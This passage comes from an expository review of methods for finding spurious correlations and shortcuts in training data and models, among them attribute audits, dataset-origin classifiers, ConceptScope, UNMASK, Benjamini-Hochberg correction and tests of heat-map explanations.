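If half the images were malignant, reversing the mark in about 37% of all images would produce a utility of 0.05. The mark would still match the diagnosis in 63% of the images, with an odds ratio of about 2.9, so a utility that looks tiny can reflect a substantial association. At the utilities of year, height and width, the estimated worst-case loss was about 0.2 AUC. If a model's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.70, for example, it would wrongly rank 30 instead of 10 of every 100 pairs of one malignant and one benign image.

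The actual loss at another clinic would probably be smaller. The calculation assumes that the cue is perfectly detectable and that its link with the diagnosis reverses completely, and few clinics would differ so much. Drenkow and colleagues call the result an approximate upper bound.

The text data were 5,201 passages from medical records in which doctors may have described patients in stigmatising language, for instance by casting doubt on what a patient said. In two of the three classification tasks, those concerning patients' compliance and their appearance or demeanour, medical specialty had a higher utility than race or sex. This agreed with an earlier study, which found that models trained on the same records probably did not encode race or sex beyond what specialty explained. A shortcut through specialty can still affect groups unequally, because in these records all the obstetrics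 and gynaecology patients were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

The third dataset contained 34,386 records from intensive care, and the task was to use measurements from patients' first 24 hours there to predict which of them would die. Missing values were among the most detectable attributes. For example, the dataset marked an unrecorded temperature with a negative number, which any model could recognise. Whether staff took a temperature may depend on hospital routine as much as on the patient's condition. Ventilator use and drugs that raise blood pressure were also easy to detect, but they may be sound reasons to expect a worse outcome. The calibration suggested that some attributes could lower AUC by up to 0.2 in the worst case.

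### Limits of auditing by attribute

The scores rank hypotheses about risk but don't prove that a model will use an attribute. Drenkow and colleagues found that a simple classifier could read the year of collection from the last layer of ordinary diagnostic models, but they note that a model can encode an attribute without the dataset being biased. The scores also don't distinguish a confounder from a useful medical sign, so someone who knows the field has to judge each attribute near the top of the list.

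Low utility does not guarantee fairness either. Skin colour scored 0.000 because it did not help to predict the diagnosis, but the score does not show whether there were enough images of dark skin for a model to learn from. The measure also relies on the recorded diagnoses being correct, so it would miss the kind of false labels that Jones and Glocker planted.

The audit examines each attribute separately, so it can miss combinations that predict the label. Each of Feng and colleagues' code words would have a utility of zero, although two together determine the label. An auditor could test pairs of attributes, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of attributes, and many pairs would occur in only a few images.

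G-AUDIT's most basic limit is that it can test only recorded attributes. If the skin collection had omitted the year and the original image size, the audit would have ranked age first and given no hint of the camera's role. A recorded attribute can stand in for an unrecorded one, as year and image size probably did for the camera, but whether the data include such a proxy is a matter of luck. Partial-input baselines don't need metadata, but they show only that some cue exists, and the analyst still has to identify it.

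## Searches for patterns that nobody listed

A confounder that isn't recorded in the metadata may still leave traces in the inputs. One kind of search shows only that a trace exists. Other kinds also identify it, but they do this by testing thousands of candidate patterns, some of which will look significant by chance.

### Guessing where an image came from

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, introduced a game called "Name That Dataset". They took 1,000 images from each of twelve collections used in object recognition and trained a simple classifier to tell which collection an image came from. The classifier was right on 39% of new images, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy kept rising as they added training images.

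Some of this was due to subject matter, since some collections had more city streets and others more single objects. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test on cars cropped out of the pictures in five collections. The classifier was right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Side views were over-represented in one collection and racing cars in another. Such biases also limited how well models worked on other collections. Scored from 0 to 100 on how well they ranked pictures with cars above the rest, car classifiers averaged 53.4 on the collection they were trained on and 27.5 on the others.

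Later datasets were far larger and supposedly more varied. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) trained a modern network to tell which of three such datasets an image came from, using a million images from each. The datasets were YFCC, which contains photographs from Flickr, and CC and DataComp, which were both gathered from the wider web. The network named the right source for 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty researchers averaged 45.4%, though they could browse the labelled training images for as long as they liked. As a control, Liu and He drew three "datasets" at random from YFCC alone. The network could memorise small training sets of this kind but scored about 33% on new images, so it does not find differences where there are none.

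A recognisable source is harmful only if it is also correlated with the label, as it was in the Covid-19 X-rays. Dataset classification is therefore a useful check before pooling data. If the classifier can tell the sources apart, a model could exploit any difference in their label rates.

We can't tell from the score what the network recognised. Liu and He tried to rule out technical traces by changing the colours, adding noise and blurring the images before training. Accuracy stayed between 75% and 81%, so they concluded that the network was using more than technical traces, though they admitted that the form of the bias remains largely unclear. In their own tests, however, a network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%, far above the human score. That should have raised doubts about whether the task required understanding the pictures.

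Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, suspected image size. The three collections hold pictures of different original sizes, and resizing them to the same format leaves faint traces that depend on the original size. The researchers trained three networks to tell the collections apart, which they did with 84% to 87% accuracy, and then showed them computer-generated textures with no content. Of 1,000 textures made at 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, the networks assigned 746 to 831 to DataComp. At 640 by 640 pixels, a common size in CC, they assigned about half to CC. New networks trained only on the difference between each picture and a resized copy of it reached 88% to 89% accuracy.

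They also shrank every picture to 112 by 112 pixels before enlarging it to the usual format, which lowered accuracy to between 68% and 72%. Some of that loss may come from blurred content rather than weaker resizing traces. Even so, the experiments together are strong evidence that size alone is enough to identify many of the images.

It is less certain how much the contents differ. Saleknia and Sabokrou grouped the images into three clusters, using features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels, and checked how well the clusters matched the collections. The match was 47%, which they call near chance. But clustering separates images by their largest differences, which could easily be between people and landscapes in every collection. The low match therefore shows that the source is not the main difference among the images, but it doesn't show that the collections have similar contents.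 A simple classifier trained on the same features scored 66.9%, but those features still contain some resizing traces, so this figure probably overstates how much the contents differ.

### The same game with web text

Text collections also have signatures. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) studied collections used to train language models, all filtered from the same public archive of web pages. A small language model fine-tuned to tell C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb apart correctly classified 74.8% of texts, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Two machine-learning researchers averaged 63% accuracy at telling C4 from FineWeb, compared with 50% for guessing.

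To find out what the classifier used, Mansour and Heckel altered the texts and trained it again:

| Texts from C4 and FineWeb | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 87.4% |
| Rewritten sentence by sentence by GPT-4o-mini | 83.2% |
| Rewritten more freely | 79.5% |
| Rewritten with as little formatting as possible | 66.0% |
| Original words, with line breaks and list marks removed | 72.4% |

The signature therefore depends little on exact wording and a good deal on formatting, but neither explains all of it. The cause was easy to find in one other collection, where the program used to extract text from web pages often put blank lines between sentences.

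These signatures affect the models trained on the texts. Mansour and Heckel report that the classifier, trained only on the original collections, could also recognise text written by models trained on each of them. In *idSCD*, Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues (2026) looked inside text classifiers to measure how strongly each keyword was associated with each label. They could often tell from the pattern of associations whether a given dataset was in the training data.

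### Sorting visual concepts

Choi and Lim (2025), in *ConceptScope*, developed a method that names what it finds. It uses CLIP, a network that places images and captions in a common space so that a picture and a fitting description get similar numbers. The method has four steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's activations for about 1.28 million images from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 classes. This produces 32,768 features, of which 3,103 remain after the researchers drop those that are never strongly active or are active almost everywhere. GPT-4o names each feature from the five images that activate it most, which cost about $7 in total. The names are only for human readers and play no part in the later steps.
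2. For each class, take the 20 strongest features and find the region of the image where each is active. Hide that region and measure how well the rest of the image matches the class name, then keep only that region and measure again.
3. Combine the two measurements into an alignment score. Features with high scores are target concepts, which are needed to recognise the class, and the others are context.
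4. Among the context concepts, mark as biases those whose average strength in the class is at least one standard deviation above the average for context concepts.

The alignment score is the mean of two ratios, averaged over sample images of the class:

necessity = match of whole image / match with the concept hidden

sufficiency = match of the concept alone / match of whole image

In Choi and Lim's example from the class "freight car", the whole image has a match of 0.25. The match falls to 0.20 when the train is hidden and rises to 0.27 when only the train is visible. These are changes by factors of 1.25 and 1.08, with a mean of about 1.17, so the train is a target concept. Hiding the railway tracks or the graffiti barely changes the match, and showing them alone lowers it, so both are context. In the class "leatherback sea turtle", about 75% of the pictures show a beach and only 15% were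 taken underwater, so the beach is a bias concept.

Choi and Lim tested ConceptScope on datasets with known biases, where each class tends to appear with a certain background or attribute. For each biasing attribute, the method had to retrieve the ten test images that showed it most strongly. On Waterbirds and CelebA, all ten were correct, as they were for two earlier methods. On NICO++, a harder dataset, 73% to 74% were correct, compared with 60% to 67% for the best earlier method. The earlier methods train a classifier and study its mistakes, so they can miss a bias if the test set contains no exceptions to it. ConceptScope works directly on the training images.

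In ImageNet and a collection of scenes, the search also found links that nobody had annotated, such as mannequins with necklaces, bridegrooms with East Asian settings, and ice rinks with New York. It found an average of 2.45 bias concepts per class.

These findings need a further check, because the last step compares a concept only with other concepts in the same class. A concept that passes the threshold in one class could be just as common in all the others, and so have no association with the label. Counting how often the concept appears in each class and computing an odds ratio would show whether there is an association.

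CLIP also determines which concepts count as essential, and it may have learned the same association that is under investigation. When Choi and Lim pasted albatrosses onto ocean and forest backgrounds, CLIP matched the word "albatross" better to the birds over the ocean (0.281 against 0.252). The alignment scores still classed the ocean as context on both backgrounds, apparently because they measure how much the match changes when a concept is hidden, not the match itself. Three versions of CLIP trained on different data also agreed closely on the categories. This makes it less likely that the categories reflect the quirks of one training set, but it is weaker evidence against the influence of associations that are common across the web.

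### Differences in plain words

An analyst can use a language model to describe how two sets of documents differ. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) added a step that checks the descriptions. One model reads a few samples from each set and proposes descriptions, such as "is military-related". A second model checks each description against more documents, and the system ranks the descriptions by how much more often they hold in one set than in the other. On 54 pairs of text sets for which people had written a description, the best version of the system produced a similar one 76% of the time. If the two sets are the classes of a training dataset, a description unrelated to the task points to a possible shortcut.

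The checking step helps reject plausible but invented differences, though it can't find one that nobody proposed. If a pattern occurs in 1% of the documents, a sample of 25 will miss it 78% of the time. Reading more samples helps, but the work grows with the amount of text and with every new comparison.

### Text features in place of a reader

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced the proposing model with a fixed list of about 61,500 labelled features. They ran each document through Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, and used a sparse autoencoder to record which features became active anywhere in the text. To compare two datasets, they subtracted each feature's frequency in one from its frequency in the other. A language model then turned the 200 largest differences into at most ten hypotheses, and another checked these against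 the documents.

They first tested this on differences they already knew, in film genre and changes of tone. A language model scored how close the findings came to the truth, from 0 to 1. The features scored 0.75 for genres and 0.80 for tones, while a language model that read both sets directly scored 0.90 and 0.78. For a single, obvious difference, direct reading works about as well or better.

The features did better when Jiang and colleagues compared the answers of one chatbot with those of nine others. Hypotheses from the features passed the check more often than those from two methods based on language models, and described larger differences on average. Three such comparisons used 3.5 million tokens (word fragments) with the features, against 25.3 million and 27.5 million with the other methods, mostly because the feature method reads each answer once and reuses the table. With only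 two sets to compare, the reduction in tokens was smaller, and the features covered the differences about as well as the other methods or slightly worse. The main finding about xAI's Grok-4 was that it ends its answers with an offer of further help 46 percentage points more often than the closest other model. One of the language-model methods also found this.

The table can also reveal links inside a single dataset, without any label. Jiang and colleagues score each pair of features by normalised pointwise mutual information:

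NPMI = ln[p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j))] / (−ln p(i, j))

Here p(i) is the share of documents with feature i, and p(i, j) is the share with both i and j. The score is 1 if the two features always occur together, 0 if they are independent and −1 if they never occur together. Many high-scoring pairs are trivial, such as "dog" and "pet", so the method keeps only pairs whose labels have different meanings.

To test the feature search, researchers hid ten generated texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis or the rules of baseball explained in slang, among 990 ordinary documents. The search found the links. A language model that read all the documents found them only for some orderings of the documents. In a set of internet comments, the search linked offensive language to mentions of race, gender and religion. In the Pile, a mixed collection of training text, it linked a question-and-answer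 format to software, and biographies to lists of categories. The first link came from a website for programmers' questions and the second from Wikipedia, so the search had picked up the source of the documents from the text alone.

The most complete case concerns Tulu-3, an assistant whose post-training data are public. In 10,000 of its example answers, features for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompt were linked to a feature for hope in the answer. The answers contained the phrase "I hope it is correct" because the dataset's makers had instructed the model that generated them to add it. A language model given the same data did not find the link. Jiang and colleagues then tested Tulu-3 on new prompts they had written and found that it had learned the phrase. Tulu-3 was especially likely to use the phrase when a problem had several parts and featured a character, and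 sometimes used it for programming problems. A comparable assistant built on the same base model never used it. This is good evidence that Tulu-3 picked up the habit from the data, although the researchers did not retrain it without those examples.

### Examples a model finds easy or hard

Dataset cartography looks for unusual examples rather than patterns. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues introduced it in *Dataset Cartography* (2020). They train a model on the dataset and, after each pass through the data, record the probability the model gives to each example's label. An example's confidence is the mean of these probabilities, and its variability is their standard deviation. Probabilities of 0.2, 0.8, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.3 over five passes give a confidence of 0.5 and a variability of 0.29.

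Plotting the two numbers gives a map with three regions. Examples with high confidence and low variability are easy to learn, those with low confidence and low variability are hard to learn, and those with high variability are ambiguous. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that the hard-to-learn region often contained labelling errors, and that the ambiguous examples contributed most to accuracy on data from other sources.

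A shortcut should make examples that fit it easy for the model and examples that contradict it hard. In the example of the two hospitals, the best possible model gives the true diagnosis a probability of only 8% on 50 scans: 25 from healthy patients at hospital A with a shadow on the lung, and 25 from ill patients at hospital B without one. Someone looking through these scans might notice the hospital markers, but the shadow is also misleading in all 50, so the map can't show which cue is the shortcut. It also can't distinguish these patients from labelling errors, because if an ill patient from A with a shadow were mislabelled as healthy, that label would get 8% too. If the marker matched the diagnosis on every scan, every example would be easy and the map would show nothing unusual.

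### Ten thousand tests at once

An association can arise by chance, and a search through many features will almost certainly find some that did. Analysts usually check for this with the p-value, the probability of an association at least as strong as the observed one if the feature and label were unrelated. If an analyst tests 10,000 features with no real link to the label and accepts every p-value below 5%, about 500 features will pass. If 100 of the 10,000 did have strong links, the analyst would find those 100 along with about 495 false ones.

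Gardner and colleagues dealt with this in their test of single words by dividing the accepted level by the number of words. That makes even one false find unlikely, but it discards many weaker links that are real. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a milder rule in 1995, which limits the expected share of false finds among everything the search reports. The analyst chooses an acceptable share q, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, and finds the largest k for which

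p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k / m) × q

The search then reports the first k features. Here is the rule for ten invented features, with q = 5%:

| Rank | p-value | Limit (rank × 0.005) | Below limit? | Reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.005 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.010 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | no | yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.025 | no | no |
| 6 | 0.044 | 0.030 | no | no |
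| 7 | 0.21 | 0.035 | no | no |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.040 | no | no |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.045 | no | no |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.050 | no | no |

Without correction, six features would pass at the 5% level. Dividing that level by ten, to 0.5%, leaves only the first. The Benjamini-Hochberg rule selects four, and the third is included because the fourth is below its own limit. In the search with 100 strong links among 10,000 features, the Benjamini-Hochberg rule would produce about five false finds instead of 495.

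Searching for pairs makes the problem much worse. The 61,500 features that Jiang and colleagues used form about 1.9 billion pairs, and a 5% test on that many unrelated pairs would produce about 95 million false positives. A high NPMI doesn't rule out coincidence, since two features that each occur only once, in the same document, get the maximum score of 1. Jiang and colleagues therefore had a language model relabel samples of the documents, then used the new labels to recompute the scores of the pairs they had found. Most of these pairs held up better under this check than those from the other methods.

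Even after correcting for multiple tests, an analyst should test any patterns on data held out from the search. The correction covers only the tests the analyst counted. It leaves out thresholds the analyst tried and dropped, and descriptions that a person or a language model rewrote after looking at the examples. It also assumes that the documents are independent, so a hundred copies of one web page can make a coincidence look like strong evidence. All copies of a document must therefore go on the same side of the split between search data and held-out data. Held-out data also give a less biased estimate of an association's strength, because a search that selects the strongest associations tends to overestimate them.

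Replication filters out most chance findings. Of the 500 false finds, only about 25 would pass a second 5% test, and in about half of those the association would have changed direction. But an association caused by a confounder will replicate in any held-out part of the same dataset, just as a legitimate one will, so replication can't separate the two.

### Patterns outside the vocabulary

A search can find only patterns that its features can express. Choi and Lim's features identified textures and facial emotions less reliably than objects, and they recommend training new ones for material such as medical scans. They also dropped about 90% of the original features to keep the rest readable. A trace of image compression, which might reveal which hospital a scan came from, is hard to name from five pictures and could easily be among those dropped. Jiang and colleagues took their text features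 from the company Goodfire, which had trained them on chatbot conversations. In a test of finding documents by their properties, these features worked best on text similar to those conversations. Ravuru and Srivastava search for a different set of text patterns in UNMASK, and that set also has gaps.

Searching one feature at a time, like auditing single attributes, misses combinations such as Feng and colleagues' paired code words.

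Dataset classifiers don't depend on a list of named features, so they can test whether a search has missed something. An analyst can remove or balance every pattern the search found, then retrain the classifier. If it still beats chance, the data contain at least one more difference that nobody has named. Mansour and Heckel's classifier still beat chance, at 72.4%, after they removed the formatting.

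## Whether the model uses the pattern

A pattern can pass every statistical check on a dataset and still have no effect on a model's decisions. Ravuru and Srivastava built UNMASK, a program that searches a dataset for patterns and then tests whether a model relies on them, without human labelling. They tried it on BERT and RoBERTa, which they had trained on the sentence pairs in MultiNLI.

### From a pattern to an edited sentence

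UNMASK works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 sentence pairs in batches of 40, without their labels, and suggests up to five surface patterns per batch. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair, for example by checking whether the second sentence contains "no", "not" or "never".
2. The program runs this code on all the pairs and tests every pattern against every label on 70% of them, using the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. It keeps associations that have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and recur in the other 30%.
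3. It then looks at pairs where the pattern is present but points to the wrong label, such as pairs with "never" that are not contradictions. If the model labels these "contradiction" more often than it does pairs without the pattern, the pattern goes on to the last step.
4. GPT-4o rewrites pairs so that the pattern disappears but the correct label stays the same. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, labels the new pair without being told the intended answer. The pattern counts as used if the probability of its associated label falls by at least three percentage points on average, with a p-value below 1%.

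GPT-4o made 625 suggestions, which yielded 172 distinct patterns with working code. The program kept the ten that scored best on a combination of odds ratio, frequency and precision. When the researchers repeated the search with an open model instead of GPT-4o, it suggested nine of the same ten.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Average fall (points) | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
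| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 | yes | yes |
| Over half the words of the shorter sentence shared | entailment | 3.18 | 13.2 | yes | yes |
| Over 40% of all distinct words shared | entailment | 3.08 | 11.4 | yes | yes |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 | yes | yes |
| "Never", "none" or "nothing" in only one sentence | contradiction | 5.58 | 8.6 | yes | yes |
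| Negation word in the second sentence | contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 | yes | yes |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | contradiction | 8.05 | 10.1 | yes | no |
| "There", "is" or "are" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | contradiction | 5.39 | 6.8 | yes | no |
| "And" or "but" in the first, "never" or "always" in the second | contradiction | 3.35 | 6.7 | yes | no |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 | no | no |

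By this test, BERT used nine of the patterns and RoBERTa six. BERT's nine are not fully separate shortcuts, since three are versions of word overlap and five involve negations or absolute words. All ten patterns passed the third step for both models, but some then failed the fourth, so over-predicting a label when a pattern is present does not prove that the pattern is the cause.

Neither model counted as using the pattern with the highest odds ratio, which Ravuru and Srivastava take as a sign that a strong association does not guarantee use. That is true, but this pattern is weak evidence for it. By the paper's figures, the odds ratio of 10.01 comes from about six held-out sentence pairs, five of them contradictions. The researchers had only 27 distinct pairs to edit, and the average fall was larger than for two of the patterns that BERT was counted as using. With so few pairs, a test at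 the 5% level would detect an effect of the observed size only 34% of the time, and a test at UNMASK's 1% level only about 15% of the time. It is therefore still unclear whether the models use this pattern.

The difference between BERT and RoBERTa is better evidence, because both models received the same edits. For three patterns, the edits clearly lowered BERT's probability for "contradiction" but lowered RoBERTa's by less than three points. RoBERTa's probability hardly changed for the pattern with "there" and "no". It fell slightly for the other two, so RoBERTa may use them weakly.

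RoBERTa's results also help address the concern that some edits changed the meaning of the sentence pairs. A reviewer checked 50 edited pairs and found that five had shifted slightly in meaning, for instance because "never" had become "rarely". If a tenth of the edits turned a contradiction into a neutral pair, and a competent model lowered its probability for "contradiction" by 70 points each time, the average would fall by seven points even if the model used no shortcut. But such edits should have lowered RoBERTa's probability too, and it hardly changed for these three patterns. There is no such control for the six patterns that both models used.

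A yes-or-no verdict also doesn't show how much a model relies on a pattern. BERT and RoBERTa both counted as using word overlap, but their results differed widely on HANS, a test set designed to expose reliance on it. On pairs like "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge", where the words match but the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, BERT was right 9.5% of the time and RoBERTa 80.5%. Training BERT to rely less on the nine patterns raised its overall HANS score from 52.4% to as much as 65.0%, which suggests that the patterns affect its behaviour outside MultiNLI.

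Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that an edit can't keep everything else in a sentence the same. In one of their examples, a single rewrite removed four of the patterns at once. The measured fall is therefore an upper limit on what any one pattern contributes. Each pattern must also be expressible in a line of code, which rules out topic, tone and most aspects of style.

### Sentiment words and insults

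The researchers also applied UNMASK to BERT models trained on two sets of film reviews, SST-2 (single sentences) and IMDB (whole reviews). The patterns it found were mostly lists of words such as "superb" or "terrible". Five patterns in SST-2 and eight in IMDB occurred often enough to test, and none counted as used by the models. The average change in probability was 0.26 points on SST-2 and 0.67 on IMDB.

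Ravuru and Srivastava consider this the correct result. They argue that sentiment words are not shortcuts, because people use them to express the verdict the model is meant to recognise. But their argument explains why it would be legitimate for the model to use these words, while the test measures whether it does. A model that recognises praise has to respond to words like "superb" in some way.

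The rules for editing are a more likely explanation. An edit that removes "superb" from a favourable review has to keep the review favourable, perhaps by saying "I would gladly watch it again", so a good model should give the same answer. A long review will also still contain other words of praise. The result therefore shows that BERT doesn't depend on those particular words when the verdict stays the same. It does seem to use the information they carry, because accuracy on IMDB fell from 92.1% to 72.2% when the researchers erased the corresponding directions from its activations.

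The results for toxic comments also count against the authors' explanation. In a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, the test counted all ten patterns as used by both models. Seven concerned subjects such as religion, race and sexual orientation, and merely mentioning these should not make a comment toxic. But the largest fall, about 67 points, came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Insults are as much a part of toxicity as "superb" is of praise, yet the test counted the insults as used and the praise as unused, so it can't show whether a pattern is spurious.

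The patterns can be useful even when it is unclear whether the model uses them. The researchers used nine of the ten to divide the comments into groups, then retrained BERT's last layer on a balanced selection. They measured accuracy on groups defined by label and the identity a comment mentions, and accuracy on the worst of these rose from 59.0% to 71.8%. An earlier study had reached 70.1% with groups labelled by hand.

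### Patterns in a preference benchmark

RewardBench2, the preference collection on which Ravuru and Srivastava ran only the first two steps, is a benchmark for reward models. It has six parts, and the patterns differ from one to another:

| Part | Pattern in the answer | Usually | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Refusal of a request involving personal information | chosen | 161 |
| Safety | Apologetic words | chosen | 25.5 |
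| Maths | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | chosen | 22.7 |
| Focus | More than 300 words | rejected | 6.4 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | rejected | 6.1 |
| Ties | Names of Harry Potter houses | chosen | 3.6 |
| Factuality | Section headings | chosen | 2.8 |

In the sixth part, which tests whether answers follow precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns passed.

The highest odds ratio is probably the least worrying, because the benchmark may be meant to reward refusing to reveal personal information. The paper attributes the house names to annotation noise, but they could be correct answers to a question about the books. Length in the Focus part is more suspicious, because a reward model that merely preferred short answers would do well there without judging their content. A good score on that part would therefore be weaker evidence of the model's quality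 than it appears. Testing a particular reward model for this preference would require shortening answers without changing their content and checking whether the scores change.

### A useful input with no link to the label

Model-level explanations can also give weight to an input that has no association with the label. Suppose a program diagnoses illness from two brightness readings on an X-ray, x₁ from the lung and x₂ from an empty corner of the image. Let z be 1 for an ill patient and −1 for a well one, and let d be the exposure, which varies from scan to scan independently of illness. Then

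y = z, x₁ = z + d, x₂ = d

The label y is the illness itself. If d is 0 or 2 with equal probability, and half the patients are ill, there are four equally common cases:

| Patient | Exposure d | Lung x₁ | Corner x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ill | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Well | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Well | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The lung reading alone can't separate the first case from the last, so the best rule based on it is right 75% of the time. A rule based on the corner alone is no better than guessing. But subtracting the corner from the lung gives z + d − d = z, which is always right. The exact solution gives the corner a weight of −1, the same size as the lung's weight of 1 but negative, although the corner is unrelated to illness. Such an input is called a suppressor because it removes noise from another input.

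Stefan Haufe and colleagues used this example in 2014 to show that the weights of even a simple linear model can be misleading. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, extended it to inputs whose noise is only partly shared. If the noise has spreads s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, the best weights satisfy

w₂ / w₁ = −c × s₁ / s₂

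so the suppressor gets some weight whenever c is not zero. They then calculated how common explanation methods would treat it. Gradients gave it credit, as did methods that measure the loss of accuracy when an input is removed or shuffled. A correction proposed by Haufe's group did not. It replaces each weight with the covariance between the input and the model's output, which is 1 for the lung in the example and 0 for the corner. Researchers have used this correction in brain imaging, for instance in *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*.

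*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found the same problem when testing more elaborate methods, including the popular SHAP and LRP, on simulated data. It adds that the effect on explanations in practice is hard to estimate and may differ between fields.

Whether these methods are wrong depends on what "important" means. Wilming and colleagues require an important input to have a statistical association with the label, and the corner has none. But the model relies on the corner. If you shuffled the corner readings among the scans, the model's accuracy would fall from 100% to 75%. The same would happen at a clinic whose scanner always made the corner black, because x₂ would be 0 and the exposure would no longer cancel out.

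The corner has a utility of zero, as does each of Feng and colleagues' paired code words, so an audit of single attributes would miss this risk. A high importance score therefore doesn't show that an input is associated with the label. A model can also ignore inputs that are associated with the label, as RoBERTa largely did with patterns associated with contradiction.

### Heat maps and unsuspected cues

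The best-known success of heat maps came in 2019, when Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a classifier that distinguished horses from cars. The heat maps highlighted a photographer's watermark that appeared more often in one class than in the other. This suggested that explanations could reveal a shortcut nobody had suspected. The same group introduced SpRAy, which clusters heat maps so that a person can inspect a few typical ones instead of thousands. Delzer and Bender later tested this method.

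Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used X-rays of hands and knees and pictures of dogs as training images, and planted a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background in one class. To confirm that a model relied on the cue, they added it to images the model had assigned to other classes and measured the share that changed to the cue's class. They compared models for which this share was above 85% with normal models for which it was below 10%.

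The study tested three kinds of explanation: heat maps, a method called TCAV that measures a model's sensitivity to a concept chosen by the user, and a ranking of the training images that most influenced a decision. When the researchers knew what to look for, heat maps and TCAV could detect the tag and the stripes, but neither detected the blur well. Heat maps also produced false positives. For dog pictures with the tag, the researchers scored the maps' similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. The maps scored 0.71 to 0.88 for models that relied on the tag and 0.73 to 0.81 for models that ignored it.

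A user who doesn't know the cue may look only at images that don't contain it. Heat maps for those images differed between the two kinds of model, often considerably. But a user normally has only one model, so can't make this comparison, and a map of an image without the tag can't highlight the tag.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They told some of them about possible spurious cues. These are the median answers for the model that relied on a cue:

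| Explanation shown | Not told about cues | Told about cues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but people rejected the model only when they had both the warning and TCAV. Some of this caution was general, because the influential training images also lowered the median for the normal model from 4 to 3 among people who had not been warned.

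*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a different way to compare explanation methods when the cue is unknown, and argues that some of these methods may be effective. Even so, the experiment with users shows that information in an explanation does little to help people who don't recognise it.

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) asked whether heat maps would have highlighted the watermark on the horse pictures anyway. They made three training sets from 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In the confounded set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the balanced set, half the dogs and half the cats had one, and the third set had no watermarks.

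Networks trained on the confounded set learned the shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on similarly confounded data but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained on the balanced set scored about 0.89 on both test sets. If heat maps reflected what a network had learned, they should have emphasised the watermark far more for the networks trained on the confounded set than for those trained on the balanced set.

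The five methods tested hardly distinguished networks trained on the confounded set from those trained on the balanced set. For both, the watermark area received about twice the average importance when a watermark was present and about the average when it was not. The presence of a watermark in the test image accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure, while whether the training set was confounded or balanced accounted for 2% to 3%. The methods assigned the watermark even more importance in networks that had never seen one during training. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no network, produced similar maps.

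The researchers then reversed the number code for brightness, so that dark pixels had high values instead of low ones. The pictures looked the same and the networks performed as well as before. Yet two of the methods now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. Those methods therefore seem to depend heavily on the raw pixel values.

One limitation of this study is that Clark and colleagues measured only the size of each pixel's contribution, not whether it counted for "cat" or for "dog". Maps that kept the direction might have separated the networks better. But people often read heat maps as Clark and colleagues did, as showing where the model "looks". The watermark on the horse photos was a real confounder, but a heat map might have highlighted it even if it had been equally common on the car photos.

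### What a heat map cannot draw

Heat maps highlight locations in an image, so they are poorly suited to cues that have no particular location. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) lists size, position, colour and the absence of something as such cues. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's unconscious signals.

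Their example is a set of 1,507 microscope images of follicles, the structures in which egg cells develop, from the ovaries of rats. The task is to tell resting follicles from growing ones by the layers of cells inside. Growing follicles also tend to be larger:

| | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Resting | 776 | 155 |
| Growing | 117 | 459 |

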